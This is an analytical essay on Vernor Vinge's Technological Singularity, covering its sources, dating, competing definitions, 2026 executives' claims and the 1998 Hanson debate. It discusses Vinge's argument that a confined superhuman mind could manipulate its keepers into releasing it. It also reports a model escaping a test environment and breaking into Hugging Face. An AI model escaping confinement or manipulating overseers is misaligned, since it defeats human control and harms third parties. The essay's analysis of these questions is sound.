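# Vinge's Technological Singularity: who takes it seriously, and why others call it science fiction

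## What Vinge claimed

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical event in which people create an intelligence greater than their own, that intelligence takes over invention, and progress becomes so fast that old models of the future fail. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and computer scientist who taught at San Diego State University and wrote prize-winning science fiction, gave the idea its name and its best-known statement. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

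The debate uses four main terms. Human-level AI can do intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In an intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, which design still better ones, at a rising pace. The mechanism behind it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps produce the next. This process can also stall, because each gain may make the next one harder to find. Vinge mostly wrote of "superhuman" or "greater than human" intelligence, and he did not assume it had to be a machine.

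### Where the idea came from

Vinge dated his use of the term "Singularity" to 1982. In a 2001 interview with *Locus* magazine, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled telling a scientific panel that a human-equivalent intelligence would very soon make things very different, because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. He published the idea in January 1983, in a short opinion column for *Omni* magazine, where he wrote that the coming transition would be "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and the dictionary has no earlier citation.

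When NASA invited Vinge to speak on the subject a decade later, he looked for precursors and found one in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the Hungarian-born mathematician who created game theory and did early work on electronic computing. Ulam mentions a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The term comes from mathematics, where a function near an essential singularity approaches no limit, finite or infinite.

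This is thin evidence of what von Neumann believed. Ulam does not say which of them made the remark, or when, and he gives it one sentence, directly after a different worry of von Neumann's, that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science. Vinge took the remark as a paraphrase of von Neumann, but thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of a superhuman intellect. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. He associated that future with Gunther Stent, a biologist who had written in 1969 about the end of progress.

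The idea of a superhuman machine was already in the literature by then. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they began to think, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added a mechanism by which machines could outstrip people.

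Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the process in stages. He thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, one could then build a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning one far faster than any before it, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave machines superb at retrieving information and uninspired at everything else, but he considered it "odds on" that there was none.

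Three years later Good compressed the argument into the passage that Vinge quotes. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design machines better than itself. An "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and he expected it to consist largely of artificial neural circuitry. Good (1965) begins *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that human survival depends on building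 one early.

Vinge thought Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, he wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This is a little hard on Good, whose condition that the machine be docile shows he had seen the problem of control, though he did not explain in the passage what would happen if that condition failed. Some later accounts, such as History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, credit Good rather than Vinge with the whole concept. That seems fair for the mechanism, and Turing had already foreseen the loss of control. Vinge combined the two ideas, named the result, and replaced Good's dates with new ones.

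### Four routes and a date

Vinge presented his essay at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, on 30 and 31 March 1993. The magazine *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version in its Winter 1993 issue. Quotations here are from the symposium paper, which is fuller. The revised version, which circulates as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), makes the same argument but omits a few asides and the abstract, which included the sentence about the end of the human era.

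The essay defines the Singularity by its cause, the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, and lists four ways of getting there:

- Computers might be developed that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people using them, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.
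- Biology might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge was also confident because there were several routes to the Singularity, so a failure on one would leave others open. He especially liked the routes that start from people, which he grouped under the name Intelligence Amplification. He thought they were very likely easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer, and decision-support software in which the user guides the program as well as the other way round. He thought the internet, as a combined human and machine tool, was progressing fastest and might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer than building AI, but admitted that he could not show it. Amplifying individuals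 might create "a rather sinister elite", and a mind built from scratch might turn out gentler than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

In the 1993 text, every route except the biological one depends on better computer hardware. Vinge added a note in a later reprint that the biological route depends on it too, indirectly. Computer performance had followed what he called an amazingly steady curve for decades, and he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years "based largely on this trend". The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years. Vinge responded with specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

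The two statements have different deadlines. Thirty years from the symposium ended in 2023. The window closes at the end of 2030, a little over four years from October 2026. Vinge said he would be "surprised" by a date outside that window, but he gave no probability.

In August 1992 the company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, and Vinge reports that the participants disagreed widely about the raw computing power of the brain. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of it, a factor of a thousand. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the gap might be ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion. If performance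 doubles every two years, a pace often associated with Moore's Law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially), a thousandfold gap closes in about twenty years. That would be 2012, which is inside Vinge's window. A gap of ten billion takes about sixty-six years to close, which would be 2058, almost half a century later.

Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware matched the brain only in the later part of Moravec's range, which runs from about 2002 to 2032, the further delay for software would push the event past 2030, the end of Vinge's window. In 2005 he still made his prediction conditional on hardware progress. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, assumes that computing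 keeps improving exponentially for another few decades, asks what the "killer app" would then be, and answers that it would be creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, sketched four scenarios and based three of them on what might happen to Moore's Law.

### The runaway, and the rise of humankind

Vinge argued that progress will be much more rapid once a greater-than-human intelligence drives it. He saw no reason why that progress should not include the creation of still more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale". This is Good's intelligence explosion with an added claim about timing. Vinge did not derive the shortening intervals from anything; he said that he saw nothing to prevent them, which leaves the burden of proof with anyone who disagrees.

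Vinge argues by analogy with evolution rather than by derivation. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because they can test solutions only in the real world. Humans can simulate the world in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Machines that ran such simulations much faster would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. According to Elon University, he repeated the comparison in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, calling the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom the closest analogy to the end of the human era.

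The analogy supports part of the claim, because a faster way of trying out ideas has drastically changed the pace of events on Earth at least once. It gives weaker support to the part that matters most for a runaway, which is that machine thought will make machines much better at thinking at ever shorter intervals, because human thought did not improve human brains in this way.

Vinge expected the change to be abrupt, "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". The trigger would probably surprise even the researchers involved, who might think they were only adjusting parameters in a model whose predecessors had been inert. He said he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two later, or even a day or two later. But he expected signs that the change was approaching. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work until the old predictions of technological unemployment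 finally came true, and radical ideas would become commonplace faster and faster.

### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge asks whether people can avoid the Singularity and answers that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argues that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, which anyone who holds back gives up to competitors. A law or custom against the technology would therefore only change who gets there first. Vinge held that this would remain true even if every government in the world understood the threat and lived "in deadly fear of it".

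That last step is the boldest and has the least support. Competition works as Vinge describes when each party believes it will gain by arriving first. If governments all expected the arrival to be a disaster for everyone, including the winner, they would have a reason to stop one another, and their success would depend on whether they could detect and prevent breaches. The essay does not discuss inspection, treaties, or whether governments could control the supply of hardware, although Vinge says most of the routes depend on hardware.

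The engineer K. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman intelligences were near, but argued that people could hold them within rules or physical confinement and use their results safely. Vinge rejected both methods. Against physical confinement, he asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. One of the masters' days would be some 2,700 years for the prisoner. Vinge thought that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Against built-in rules, such as the laws Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, Vinge again argued from competition. He said that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that rivals would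 favour the more dangerous model.

Vinge thought the physical extinction of the human race was possible, and perhaps not the most frightening outcome. He wrote that a world of superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability. Some of these might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very human-like, but with a single-minded dedication that in our era "would put them in a mental hospital".

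Vinge called the Singularity inevitable but argued that people could still influence how it unfolds. He wrote that people are its initiators, and that even the largest avalanche is set off by small things. They are free to set the initial conditions and so make the outcome less hostile, although he conceded that they may not know how best to do so.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs at a higher speed, like the prisoner in the locked house. Strong superhumanity is a mind of a higher kind, though he found it hard to say precisely what that would be. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, doubting that running it at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. If the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first and then run fast, he suggested, the result might be different.

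Vinge's case against confinement requires only the weak kind of superintelligence, since a very fast human-like mind could outwit the people confining it. His picture of the world after the Singularity depends on the strong kind. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence rested on the weak model, and he thought the best guesses about that world would come from thinking about the strong one.

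Vinge guessed that strongly superhuman entities would probably communicate at widely varying rates, some far beyond speech or writing. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He saw a problem even in the most benign version, in which humans become their own successors and live as long as they like. After a few thousand years, a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To go on living it would have to grow, and eventually it might feel little kinship with the person it had once been. Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which presupposes separate minds with limited communication between them. This strangeness is also the basis for the related claim that people cannot know the future beyond the Singularity.

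### What would show him wrong

Vinge conceded that the Singularity might not happen: "Well, maybe it won't happen at all." He then described what failure would look like and named two critics of machine minds. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in 1989 that human understanding involves something computation cannot reproduce. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program does not understand symbols just because it manipulates them according to rules. Vinge wrote that if either was right, we might never see a Singularity. He made the same concession about the ten-billionfold gap in hardware.

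Penrose's argument is a more serious objection to Vinge than Searle's because, if sound, it would limit what computers can do. Searle's argument concerns understanding, not performance, so a machine that understood nothing in his sense might still design a better machine. Neither argument rules out improving human brains by biological means, which is one of the routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge lists.

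Vinge expected that if the Singularity was not coming, hardware performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work needed to sustain the trend. The world would end up with very powerful machines but no way to improve them further, and nothing would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably regard the period as a golden age, but that it would also be the end of progress.

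Vinge returned to the question at length in February 2007, at a seminar of the Long Now Foundation (2007), which promotes long-term thinking. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still regarded the Singularity as the most likely outcome for the near future, barring catastrophe, but considered three alternatives as a planning exercise. In the first, the great powers return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, and this time it may end civilisation. In the second, population falls gently and a long, prosperous human era follows. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He feared that the third was much more plausible than the second, and he urged self-sufficient settlements away from Earth as the best hope of long-term survival.

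In 1993 Vinge had suggested that the Singularity might fail because chips would become too complex for people to design. By 2007 he had a different explanation, in which the trouble began with software that nobody could work out how to write. Projects meant to exploit more powerful hardware would fail on a growing scale, until no amount of money could hide the failures. Demand for better chips would fall because no one could use them properly, and manufacturers would slow down. Moore's Law would then fail with no physical barrier in sight. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams", and the first symptom he listed was that writing software would remain the province of software engineering. He pictured ageing enthusiasts in retirement homes in 2040, ten years after the end of his predicted window, asking where the Singularity was.

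## Three different claims that share the name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of superintelligence, noticed that people were using the word "Singularity" for three separate theses. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) called them accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, and gave each a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

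Vinge's 1993 essay makes all three claims. He took his dates from the trend in computer hardware and his mechanism from Good, and he added that old models of the future would fail. A reader who accepts one claim can easily assume that the others follow.

### Accelerating change

The core claim is that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lives, but technological change speeds up because new technology helps produce more technology. The recent past is therefore a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI and other inventions will arrive.

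The best-known advocate is the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who bases his forecasts on a "law of accelerating returns". Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, summarises the argument in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). Kurzweil argues that evolution uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, so progress grows exponentially. He adds that as a process such as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the growth rate itself increases. A quantity that doubles every two years grows thirty-twofold in a decade, but if the doubling time shrank steadily from two years to one over that decade, it would grow more than a hundredfold.

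Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He thinks a method such as shrinking the transistors on a chip gives exponential growth until it reaches its limits, and then a different method replaces it and the growth continues.

The strong claim is testable because Kurzweil published dates. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* put human-level AI at around 2029 and a merger of people and computers at around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The claim gains support if such dates keep proving right, and is refuted if they miss by decades. The law itself is harder to refute, because when one technology stalls, a defender can say that the next has yet to take over, and the law sets no limit on how long that may take. Past data also help less than they seem to, because growth that will eventually level off can look exponential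 early on.

### The event-horizon claim

Yudkowsky considers this the original meaning of the word and names Vinge as its advocate. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. The core claim is that once technology improves on human intelligence, whether through AI or brain-computer interfaces, the future will differ in kind from the present and be stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict its moves, a person would have to play chess as well as it did.

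Nobody can test either version directly until a superhuman intelligence exists. After that, the core claim would gain support if competent forecasters began to fail much more badly than before, and on basic questions such as who or what makes the important decisions. Surprise alone would not be enough, since people have often misjudged the effects of ordinary inventions. The core claim would be wrong if life went on much as informed people had expected. The strong claim is easier to refute because it allows no exceptions. It would be wrong if even one informative kind of forecast about the new era reliably came true.

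### The intelligence explosion

The third claim is Good's feedback loop, which Yudkowsky also defends. Yudkowsky's core claim rests on the premise that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so any technology that produced human or machine minds smarter than the smartest people could start the loop. In his strong claim, he borrows a threshold from nuclear chain reactions, under which each improvement must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size.

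If each improvement leads to 0.9 others, the first produces about ten in all, counting itself, and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1 others, the process keeps growing, with about 2.6 improvements in the tenth round and about 117 in the fiftieth. Yudkowsky also expects the rounds to come at the speed of transistors rather than human neurons, and to produce superintelligence before reaching physical limits. That speed is a separate claim, which doesn't follow from the multiplication.

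A long run of improvements in AI made by AI would confirm the strong claim, provided that people contributed less each time and the gains got neither smaller nor slower. If AI took over all the research and progress still slowed down, that would be strong evidence against the claim. A failure in one part of the field would be weaker evidence. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three kinds of runaway: one driven by better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" one that needs automated chip production as well. Software improvements might therefore stall while a slower feedback loop that includes chips still ran away.

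### How many meanings circulate

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature.

| Meaning | What the word refers to |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth in technology, with economic and social change to match |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
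| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones come into existence |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for example when AI succeeds humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger gains and more instability, until a crisis |
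| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time |

Some of these are nearly opposites, since acceleration ends at an inflexion point, whereas an intelligence explosion is a reason for it to continue. Sandberg thinks few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, but some critics assume from the mathematical name that this is the claim, and reject the whole idea as physically impossible. Other critics want to drop the term.

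Sandberg's three main groupings match Yudkowsky's schools, and Sandberg credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing them in 1998. Sandberg's longer list usefully separates the arrival of superintelligence from the feedback loop that might produce it or follow it. People who use the same meaning can still disagree about scale and speed. They may be thinking of one machine or small group pulling ahead, or of the whole economy changing, on anything from a computer timescale to a historical one.

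### Why none of the claims entails another

Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Predicting the world of 2099 by extending Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI means claiming to foresee what such minds will do, which is impossible under the strong event-horizon claim. It also means assuming that progress will continue at its old pace, which is inconsistent with the strong explosion claim. The core claims are compatible, but one can come true without the others.

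Exponential progress doesn't require self-improving machines. Sandberg describes an economic model in which every industry buys what it needs from the others. If the industries reinvest everything they make, output grows exponentially even though nobody invents anything. Computing could likewise keep getting cheaper at a steady rate for another half-century with human engineers still designing the hardware. Kurzweil's curves would then hold without an intelligence explosion. Forecasting might even be easier than usual, because the curves would be smooth.

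Machines could also overtake people without any acceleration. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year from a very low start. If people score 100 on an invented scale, a machine that starts at 10 and gains three points a year catches up after thirty years. Observers would probably still be surprised, because people notice differences near their own level more readily than differences far below it. If the machines stopped improving ten years later, at 130, because the next design was too hard even for them, greater-than-human intelligence would exist and the world might be very hard to predict, but Good's intelligence explosion would not have happened.

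A runaway could produce results that people still understand. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so machines might improve one another at a rising pace and still produce proofs, designs and experiments that people could follow. Good seems to have counted on something like this. He wanted the ultraintelligent machine to tell people how to keep it under control, which would be useless if they could not understand the advice. Such a runaway would also throw off Kurzweil's dates, since Yudkowsky's chain reaction need not follow a smooth exponential curve.

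Teams of people and computers are the most awkward case. Vinge counted them among the routes to superhuman intelligence, so a team that outperformed every unaided person could meet his definition without including a superhuman machine. Yudkowsky's core claim allows for something similar, because he expects people with brain-computer interfaces to use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces. But a team that worked only on medicine or mathematics would not set off an intelligence explosion. If the team worked on improving itself, human thinking speed would limit each round of improvement as long as the work still needed people. The event-horizon claim is the hardest to apply, because some of the people who supposedly couldn't understand the new intelligence would be part of it.

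### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 the leaders of three frontier companies, which develop the most capable AI models, described the Singularity as close or already present. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, was the most cautious. He closed the keynote of Google's developer conference in May by saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, was on the horizon. According to NDTV's *Google's AI Boss Hints Bots May Surpass Human Intelligence Soon*, he thought people would come to realise that "we are standing at the foothills of singularity".

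Hassabis gave a loose definition in an interview reported in Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, saying that the word, at least as he interpreted it, "means the era that we're in". This fits poorly with his metaphor, because people cannot be at the foot of something they are already in. His evidence, all of which concerns accelerating change, was that AI agents were starting to work, coding was starting to work properly, and parts of science and mathematics were progressing faster.

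He went further in a conversation at the same conference. According to La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google*, he said that AGI was a very few years away and would transform civilisation so much that nobody could predict with certainty what would follow. He expected very fast incremental improvement, not the arrival of superintelligence on a particular day. Hassabis therefore held a mild form of the event-horizon claim about the near future and the accelerating-change claim about the present. He did not say in these remarks that AI had begun to improve itself in a runaway loop.

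Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a bolder claim on the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said. "This is the moment." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many commentators connected his remark to the disclosure.

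Altman's reasons had little to do with the break-in. The fullest quotation is in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, where he said that what had been a far-off dream ten years before was now happening. The newspaper adds that he described AI as advancing along an exponential curve with no single tipping point, which is the accelerating change claim again. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself, but the remarks in The Indian Express contain no such claim.

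Altman had used stronger language in a June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." "Takeoff" normally means the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, so this comes closer to asserting an intelligence explosion. A black hole's event horizon is both a limit on what outsiders can see and a point of no return. Vinge meant the first, and Altman appears to have meant the second. The same post predicted that AI would produce new scientific insights by 2026 and that robots doing physical work would be commonplace by 2027, a timetable that someone who thought the future had become unpredictable would not have offered.

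Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual version with Kurzweil's, which he describes as an unmistakable break. The two are closer than that suggests, since Kurzweil's law also describes a continuous curve. Altman adds the claim that the present is the decisive point on the curve, but the shape of the curve is not evidence for that. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, points out in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that from anywhere on an exponential curve, the part ahead looks impossibly steep and the part behind looks flat, so every generation will feel that it lives at the turning point. Seth thinks people will be able to identify the Singularity only in hindsight.

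Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, had been making similar announcements for longer. At the launch of its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he spoke of an "intelligence Big Bang". The explanation quoted in Windows Central's *Elon Musk says we're in the "intelligence big bang"* was about humanoid robots that would let the model form hypotheses and test them in the real world, which is a different idea from Good's explosion despite the similar name. In the summer of 2026 he wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity," in reply to a post about recent advances that included the Hugging Face incident. It is unclear from the reply which of the three claims he meant.

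### The replies

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of these executives had defined the term. So in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* he tried several definitions himself and argued that AI met none of them, because people have not merged with machines, can still look ahead, and can still switch the systems off. He pointed out that a person at OpenAI had launched the run that ended at Hugging Face, and argued that ordinary safeguards would have prevented it. He called Hassabis's "foothills" a safer description.

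Marcus tested whether AI had reached Good's ultraintelligent machine using ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. By his count in the summer of 2026, AI could do no more than two. This is a fair test of Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass people in every intellectual activity. It is a weaker test of whether an intelligence explosion has begun, because a machine might become very good at designing AI without being able to write a film. Marcus also cited employers who were rehiring people after boasting of AI-driven job cuts. This counts against the more extravagant claims about automation, but none of the three schools depends on those claims.

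In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney define the Singularity as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and starts improving itself, and argue that current systems do neither. Developers fix a language model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, before releasing it. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. To make it smarter, people would have to start another training run, with new data and thousands of specialised chips. Riemer and Peter also reject the comparison with human intelligence, because they do not think people and machines can be ranked on a single scale.

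They are right that a model does not become more intelligent by running. But Good's argument requires only that a machine can design a better one, not that it can rewrite itself, and a model with fixed weights could in principle do that by working on its successor. Riemer and Peter acknowledge that models already generate training data and write code for their own supporting software, but note that people start and direct each of these processes. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the research AI does and whether each gain makes the next come sooner. Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, although he agreed that the systems lacked continual learning. He compared them to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live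 Science that AI was slowly reaching the point where it does most of the work of improving AI. He was not impressed by this as a sign of the Singularity, because people have been using tools to make better tools since the age of flint.

Musk made a more specific claim in the autumn. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about where the zeros of a certain function lie. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that two days later Musk replied to a post about the proof, declaring that undeniable superintelligence had arrived and welcoming readers to the Singularity. He did not say which model he meant. In Sandberg's terms, Musk was asserting the emergence of superintelligence, without saying whether a feedback loop is running.

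Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of the methods behind current AI, replied that there was still no car that could drive itself in all conditions, although most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours. He added that robots could not match what an untrained eight-year-old can do. These examples concern skill in the physical world, so they would not count against a definition of superintelligence based on intellectual work alone, but they do count against the idea that one spectacular result shows general superiority. Vinge's own standard was broad. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) describes creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Even if mathematicians confirm the proof, it would show extraordinary ability in only one field, and by Alpöge's own account a person and a machine achieved it together.

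## Whether the future beyond the Singularity is unknowable

Good had already described runaway growth in machine intelligence. Vinge added the event-horizon claim, that people cannot see past it. He came to this idea by struggling to write about an intelligence greater than his own. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his story collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, where he calls a singularity "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied" and adds that the world will then "pass beyond our understanding". The second claim is stronger, because the first allows that somebody may find the new models.

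Vinge argues for the stronger claim by analogy. Superhuman minds would be to people roughly what people are to animals, and animals cannot foresee what people will do, so people could not foresee what superhuman minds will do. One objection is that people, unlike animals, can reason their way to an answer if they have long enough. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed offers a reply. A human who thought for a thousand years might get no closer to a higher kind of mind than that dog would get to a human one. The argument works only if the step from human to superhuman resembles the step from dog to human.

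### The 1998 discussion

The economist Robin Hanson organised the most thorough early examination of Vinge's idea. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open debate followed in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished comments by eight participants as a book chapter.

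Vinge reduced his position to the claims that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that this would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second claim is much milder than the "opaque wall across the future" of his 1993 essay. He also found these critics unusual because they mostly accepted that someone could build a machine equal to a human, which most people he talked to doubted, but did not think superhuman minds would be unknowable.

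Hanson objected to the idea that intelligence is a single ladder on which each creature is baffled by those well above it. He argued that goldfish do not understand people because goldfish cannot think abstractly at all. People can, and they already know a good deal about minds in general, so they should be able to grasp the general nature of a more capable mind. They can also work in groups, which manage systems that no single member understands. Damien Sullivan made a similar point in the email debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998). He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, and he concluded that companies were already superhuman in what they could produce. This comparison only partly supports Hanson, because the engineers behind a 747 are all human and can explain their parts to one another, and nobody knows whether a superhuman mind's work would divide into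 parts that individual people could understand.

The programmer Hal Finney questioned the comparison with animals. Insects probably understand nothing, he wrote, so the useful question is whether their built-in model of the world works when people are in it. It often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom would catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans without understanding what humans think. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict simple aspects of posthuman behaviour, at the level of detail they can handle. But a butterfly's rule for avoiding large animals does not help it anticipate insecticide, so the predictions people can still make may not be the most important ones.

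The writer Damien Broderick thought the wall prevented confident forecasting, and he saw this as a reason for harder thinking and public debate. Vinge agreed that this was part of what he had meant. He pointed out that a singularity in physics is where a simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it, and he did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

Yudkowsky tried to show that the disagreement was about speed. He asked sceptics whether the world a million or a billion years from now would be unknowable to people today. Anyone who said yes, he argued, believed that such a change was possible and merely expected it to happen at a comfortable pace. Hanson also pressed Vinge on timing. If progress depends on how fast processors run, he asked, why did it accelerate so much over a hundred thousand years in which human brains ran no faster? He also asked why a century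 of much faster computers had done so little to speed it up. Finney replied that there might be a threshold, and that there might still be too few computers to matter. Hanson answered that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept their usual pace, the economy would double perhaps every two years. That is growth of about 41 per cent a year, far beyond anything in economic history but slow compared with the days or months that Vinge had in mind.

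Vinge would not commit to a rate of change. He said he liked to speculate, that his speculations often conflicted, and that nothing in his two points specified what the posthuman world would be like. Hanson gave up, saying "O.K. Uncle". He concluded that Vinge's "singularity" seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his more dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast. This is slightly unfair, because Vinge had offered his analogy with evolution as a reason to expect rapid change, but the analogy doesn't provide the rate Hanson was asking for.

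### What economics and physics would still constrain

Two months before the debate, another member of the list had claimed that nobody could assign a probability to any action of a superintelligence that the laws of physics allowed. Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, answered that his opponent probably could not think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but that other people could. A method may exist even if one person cannot find it. Leitl (1998), replying in the same thread, thought that forecasts across decades of dramatic growth were dangerous because they create a mirage of control. That is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts, but not to dismiss all forecasts, since a forecaster can avoid the mirage by giving wide ranges.

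Hanson's economic argument relies on selection. If many posthuman beings compete for energy and materials, those that copy themselves faster or use their resources better will become more common, whatever they are thinking about. An observer can therefore predict the trend without understanding their thoughts. Bostrom, who took part in the 1998 discussion, agreed that economic rationality should make some behaviour predictable if several independent agents compete, but he suspected that there might not be several. If one agent controlled everything, there would be no selection, and a forecaster would need to know what that agent wanted.

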